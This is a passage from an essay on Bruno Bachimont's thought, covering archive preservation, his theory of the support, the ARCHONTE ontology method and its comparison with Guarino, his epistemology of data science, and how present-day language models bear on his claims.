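Bachimont made his broadest claim about the third problem of 2005, keeping recordings in use. He wrote that conservation includes both preserving the physical contents and passing on their "tradition de lecture", the habits and knowledge with which people read them. A viewer in 2100 might have a perfect copy of a satirical sketch but not know which minister it mocked. To prevent this, an archive has to keep offering readings of its holdings through exhibitions, research and new programmes.

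In his slides, Bachimont contrasts a "genealogical" approach to reuse, which places an extract in its original context, with an "amnesic" one, which treats it as stock footage. The cormorant footage in the Gulf report is an example of amnesic reuse. The distinction also makes INA's current audience figures hard to interpret. Garnier (2026) reports 2.2 billion video views in 2025 and more than 40 YouTube channels. These figures show that people watch the archives, but not whether they understand where the clips came from.

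An archivist who puts storage first can point to ancient Egypt, where inscriptions outlasted the last people who could read hieroglyphs by some fourteen centuries before scholars learned to read them again. Bachimont could reply that the decipherment relied on Greek and Coptic, which people could still read, and that the inscriptions had been of little use as a record in the meantime. But there is still good reason to digitise first when money is short, because a tape that decays without a copy can never be recovered, as a lost way of reading sometimes can. This holds even if Bachimont is right that preservation takes more than storage.

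He continued to work on the question after his years at INA. In *Archive et numérique*, Grandjean (2013) introduced a report of one of his lectures with the headline that conserving content is not conserving a memory. Bachimont later wrote a book on the subject, *Patrimoine et numérique* (2017), whose subtitle refers to both a technique and a politics of memory. This fits his view that a society has to organise the work of remembering and cannot leave it to a store of files alone.

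In *Archive et mémoire*, Bachimont (2021) describes another problem, which digitisation itself creates. A digital archive has to keep up with current technology to remain readable, so its contents show the past without showing signs of age. A bulletin from 1965 can play in the same window as yesterday's news, with no worn tape or old machine to indicate when it was made. Bachimont wants archives to restore a sense of distance from the past and make possible what he calls "historical empathy".

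## Teaching, research management and philosophy at Compiègne

Bachimont's complaint that digital archives show the past without showing its age is one case of a broader claim, that what people can learn from a record depends partly on the material that carries it. He had argued this in his habilitation memoir, which he defended on 12 January 2004. Stiegler and Rastier, two members of his 1996 jury, were also on the habilitation jury. By then he was teaching a course on ontologies, to which he refers readers for the medieval debate over whether general terms name anything real.

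### Two laboratories

Bachimont had contact with Costech long before he moved there from Heudiasyc, the computing laboratory, since he thanks colleagues from both in the memoir. As head of research from 2006, he was responsible for research across the whole university rather than for either laboratory.

Costech dates from 1993 and does humanities and social science within an engineering school. In its 2016 evaluation file, Costech describes three teams working at different scales. CRED studies how tools shape individual experience and designs perceptual aids for people with a sensory impairment. EPIN studies what people do with digital media, from literature to politics. CRI studies innovation and the economy.

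The laboratory's leadership had recently been unstable. Laurence Monnoyer-Smith left in May 2013, Olivier Gapenne filled in for two months, and François Sebbah stayed for just over a year before Serge Bouchardon took over in September 2014. The philosopher François-Xavier Guchet is a later director, according to his undated Sorbonne Université profile, *François-Xavier Guchet*. CRED studies how technique enters into human experience, a question close to the one Bachimont had asked in 2004.

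### How a medium shapes knowledge

In the memoir, Bachimont defines a piece of knowledge as the ability to carry out an action for a purpose. An object's shape can store this ability. For example, electric shears that require both hands on the handle keep the user's fingers away from the blades, so the user doesn't have to remember the safety rule. Bachimont calls objects that guide actions on things "instruments", and objects that guide thinking, such as documents, "inscriptions".

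The central thesis of his theory of the support is that the physical properties of an inscription's support, and of the marks on it, condition what a reader can understand. A reader of a bound book can keep a finger in one chapter while checking another, which is awkward with a scroll, so the book makes comparison easier even when the words are the same. This is a weaker claim than saying that these properties determine understanding, and Bachimont places himself between people who think inventions dictate how a society thinks and people who think society decides everything about its inventions.

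He also claims that all knowledge has a technical origin, which is a much stronger claim than the thesis about media needs. Knowing how to do something means being able to repeat it. Repetition requires memory, memory requires a material structure that lasts, and Bachimont counts any structure that prescribes a repetition as technical. This includes the apparent counterexample of a child who learns to walk without any tool, because he counts the child's own body as a technical support. Every memory is then technical by definition, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

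The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a rival account, the language of thought, which is close to Pylyshyn's view. It holds that people think in inner symbols with their own vocabulary and grammar. This explains why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Bachimont answers that consciousness has no interior where such symbols could exist. For him, thinking is rewriting an inscription, from a page onto the body or from the body onto itself.

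Fodor could accept much of this, since the brain is part of the body and symbols in it would be physical inscriptions. He and Bachimont disagree about whether the rewriting is mechanical. Bachimont says it is not, but he lists this among the theses of his theory, and he had already needed it as a premise in 1996.

### From Goody's list to the computer program

The British anthropologist Jack Goody had argued that writing changes how people think as well as recording what they say. According to Bachimont, Goody held that writing produced three structures. A list takes items out of the flow of speech, and the writer has to decide which ones belong together. A table relates items by their position, so even a gap can be informative, as when Mendeleev used gaps in his table of the elements to predict undiscovered ones. A formula lets people reason from the form of signs without thinking about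 their meaning. Bachimont adds, as an example, that a reader who sees the Latin words *rosa* and *rosae* on one page can notice a declension and so begin a grammar.

He then asks what computing adds. Writing sets out in space what speech delivers over time, and computing does the reverse, because a program is a fixed text that a machine turns into a sequence of steps. He calls the gain systematic exploration. For example, a driver can make ten deliveries in 3,628,800 different orders. Nobody would write them all out, but a short program can check every order and keep the quickest route.

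The memoir matches each of Goody's structures with one from computing. The last column below explains the pairing.

| Writing | Computing | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| List | Program | The machine works through the cases |
| Table | Network | The cells pass results to one another |
| Formula | Layer | People can ignore the calculations underneath |

A spreadsheet is a simple example of the second row, since changing one price changes every total that depends on it. For the third row, a programmer can write "sort these names" without thinking about the thousands of comparisons the machine will make.

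Bachimont's neat parallel with Goody rests on less evidence than Goody's own argument. Goody compared societies with and without writing, while Bachimont derives his three structures from the way computers work. His main example is that the genetic code belongs to computational thinking as the classification of species belongs to writing. A sceptic could reply that a program is a list of instructions, and that Euler reasoned about a network of bridges with pen and paper in 1736. Bachimont himself traces computing back to the formula, through Hilbert and Turing. Computational reason may therefore continue what writing began.

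Systematic exploration is the hardest part to explain away. In 1976, two mathematicians used a computer to check well over a thousand cases and so proved that four colours are enough for any map. No one could follow that proof in the traditional way, by reading every line. Bachimont also writes that people often cannot connect the results of a long calculation to the reasoning behind the program, and that knowledge engineering should help them do so.

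### Building an ontology with ARCHONTE

ARCHONTE is Bachimont's method for one part of that job, deciding what the terms in an ontology mean. Concepts are labelled with ordinary words, whose meanings shift with context, but a formal program needs symbols that mean the same thing everywhere. Bachimont deals with this in three stages.

The first produces a "differential" ontology, which sets out meanings. The designer collects texts written by people in the field and uses software to find words that occur in similar contexts. In the MENELAS texts, "apical" and "anterior" both appeared with "infarction" and "territory", which suggests they belong to the same family of terms. The designer then picks the meaning the task requires for each word and arranges the concepts in a tree.

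Four principles determine each concept's place in that tree. The designer has to state what the concept shares with its parent, how it differs from its parent, how it differs from its siblings, and what property makes the siblings comparable. In one of Bachimont's examples, the parent "political mandate" has two children, deputy (a member of the National Assembly) and mayor.

| Principle | Deputy | Mayor |
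|---|---|---|
| Shared with the parent | A political mandate | A political mandate |
| Different from the parent | Elective | Elective |
| Property that siblings share | Has a level of government | Has a level of government |
| Different from the sibling | National | Local |

The third row stops the designer from defining deputies by their level of government and mayors by something unrelated, such as the size of their town. Without a common property, nobody could tell whether the two definitions exclude each other.

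Many French politicians used to be both deputy and mayor, but this tree has no place for a deputy-mayor. Such a concept would inherit "national, not local" from one parent and "local, not national" from the other. Bachimont accepts that allowing each concept only one parent can seem artificial, but argues that a concept with two parents is ambiguous. A centaur, for example, has two legs if it is a man and four if it is a horse.

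The second stage produces a "referential" ontology, in which each concept stands for a set of individuals. The designer can therefore add "deputy-mayor" as the overlap between the set of deputies and the set of mayors, without giving it a meaning of its own. If Anne and Karim are deputies, and Karim and Louise are mayors, then Karim is the only deputy-mayor.

In the third stage, the designer writes the result in a language a machine can run, producing a "computational" ontology. A program can then classify Karim as a deputy-mayor and include him in a search for mayors.

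French law has barred deputies from serving as mayors since 2017, so the set of serving deputy-mayors is now empty, but the definitions of deputy and mayor have not changed. This is a good practical reason to keep the first two stages separate.

By 2004, designers had used ARCHONTE to build five ontologies, ranging from 91 concepts for cycling to 1,832 for medicine, and Raphaël Troncy and Antoine Isaac had built an editor for the method. The medical ontology is weak evidence for ARCHONTE, though, because it came from MENELAS, and Bachimont published the article behind this part of the memoir only in 2000. The sizes don't show whether another method would have worked better or faster.

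### Guarino's formal approach

Nicola Guarino, a leading researcher on ontologies, started from logic. His method, as Bachimont describes it, tests a hierarchy by asking what kind of property each concept is. A property is "rigid" if anything that has it must have it in every possible situation, and "anti-rigid" if nothing that has it must have it. With □ for "necessarily":

- Rigid: ∀x (P(x) → □P(x))
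- Anti-rigid: ∀x (P(x) → ¬□P(x))

"Human being" is rigid, because Karim could not stop being human and still be Karim, while "student" is anti-rigid, because any student might not have been one. If a designer wrongly made "human being" a kind of student, Karim would be a student in every possible situation, since he is human in all of them. This would contradict the anti-rigidity of "student". Guarino's rule therefore forbids placing a rigid concept under an anti-rigid one, but it allows the correct order, with students as a kind of human being.

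Guarino takes a messy hierarchy and removes the links that break the rules, whereas Bachimont starts with a strict tree and relaxes it. Guarino also wants a general framework that holds for every field, which Bachimont calls metaphysics. Bachimont thinks an ontology describes how people in one field talk and think for one task, and that it will need revising when their practice changes.

Guarino has a strong case. A hospital and an insurer can exchange records safely only if they agree on what a patient is, and a framework tied to one task at one hospital won't provide that shared definition. Designers can also use his rules to catch real errors without knowing any medicine. But the rules can't supply the definitions. "Deputy" and "mayor" are both anti-rigid, so the test for rigidity can't distinguish them, and a person still has to decide that "student" is anti-rigid before the rule can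 apply. Bachimont presents ARCHONTE as the work that comes before formal methods, and he admits that his formal results are very close to Guarino's. A designer could sensibly use both methods.

He also acknowledges the limits of ontologies, including his own. Precise ones become too complex to use, they are hard to adapt to a new task, and some concepts, such as the timbre of an instrument, need an example to listen to rather than a definition. He concludes that an ontology should mostly guide people through relevant documents, and adopts Rastier's suggestion that it should be more like an anthology.

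This put him at odds with Tim Berners-Lee's plan for a "semantic web", in which programs would exchange data and complete tasks so that people didn't have to. Berners-Lee's plan is better for tasks where nobody wants to read the sources, such as matching *Flug* in one airline's database with *vol* in another's. Bachimont's approach suits historians, who do want to read the sources.

Two books followed. The title of *Ingénierie des connaissances et des contenus* (2007) combines the subjects of the memoir's second half, formal knowledge and documents. *Le sens de la technique*, dated 2010 or 2011, corresponds to the philosophical first half.

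### Texts as data

As large collections of data became common, Bachimont asked whether people could learn from them in the way they learn from measurements. *Le numérique comme milieu* (Bachimont, 2015) starts from Kant's account of Newton's physics. For example, the maker of a thermometer uses the physics of heat to build it, and the user relies on the same physics to interpret the reading, so the measurement and the law belong to one theory.

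He argues that data science has no such common theory. Suppose a researcher wants to study a century of political speeches. She combines speeches, newspaper reports and online comments because they are all available as files, although people wrote them for very different reasons. She then groups the words with an algorithm that would work equally well on shopping receipts, and displays the groups as a coloured map, which her readers interpret by habits learned from other maps. Bachimont finds a break between the data and their origin, between the processing and the data, and between the picture and the calculation. Nothing in the procedure securely connects the correlations to the world, though they may look plausible.

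With human subjects, counting words also loses what the speakers meant. If the word "liberty" becomes twice as common in the speeches, the count treats each use as the same fact, though one speaker may have meant the abolition of slavery, another may have meant lower taxes, and a third may have been sarcastic. Bachimont's essay *Le nominalisme et la culture* concerns the danger that treating texts as facts to be counted loses the human meaning the researcher set out to study. Nominalism is the view that only individual things exist and that general terms are just labels for them. Bachimont doesn't use the word only as a criticism, since in 2004 he had called his own approach to ontologies nominalist.

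The case for counting is that nobody can read a hundred thousand speeches. A scholar who reads two hundred may choose untypical ones, and a count can show this. Other people can repeat the count, and it may reveal a slow change that no single reader would notice. According to the theory of the support, writing made grammar possible by bringing scattered material together, which is even a reason to favour such methods.

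Bachimont acknowledges that the three breaks are also the strength of data science, because they let researchers combine material that would otherwise stay apart, and he calls them potentially major advances. In an article for the journal *Azimuth* the following year, he again praised digital technology as a remarkable tool for such synthesis. He asks for an "epistemology of data", an account of when the results count as knowledge, which leaves room for the methods to mature.

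Bachimont probably overstates the gap between data and the world. Sampling theory connects a set of data to the population it came from. Researchers can also test a model on cases that weren't used to build it, as when a hospital checks last year's predictions against this year's patients. A model that keeps passing such tests is more than plausible, wherever its data came from. But correctly predicting which speeches will contain "liberty" wouldn't tell a historian what the speakers meant, so Bachimont's point about meaning holds up better than his point about truth.

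### Present-day AI

No statement by Bachimont on generative AI from 2023 to 2026 has been found, though he may well have made one. The title of his 2024 lecture in Lausanne, "Intelligence has always been artificial", fits the theory of the support, in which thinking always depends on technical objects. His undated slides on digital literacy, *Numérique et littératie*, list "algorithmic governmentality" (roughly, governing people through automated analysis of their data) and transhumanism among the changes that digital technology brings to human life. These are headings and don't amount to a position on AI policy.

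In 2004, Bachimont wrote that adapting an ontology to a new use depends on context and practice, so nobody could formalise the work and only practitioners and designers could do it. That limit no longer holds, because today's language models can take a description of a new task and redraft the concept tree, with a definition for each branch. They can also handle words whose meaning changes from one sentence to the next, without a designer fixing the meaning first.

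This result is awkward for him because the models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and he had used the same principle to find candidate terms for ARCHONTE. Their success supports his view that meaning depends on use, but it weakens his case for leaving the interpretation to people.

Bachimont had wanted software to bring documents together for readers, not to reason in their place. By 2026, AI systems could carry out long reasoning on their own, including in mathematics, so this position can no longer rest on what machines cannot do, though it can still rest on responsibility. He wanted users to be able to reject a connection that a program proposed, and a patient or a historian may want that however good the program is.

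He still works on the subject as a supervisor. Since 2024 he has directed a doctoral thesis on complexity and AI, in epistemology and the history of science and technology. According to Costech, the student trained in computer engineering and management.
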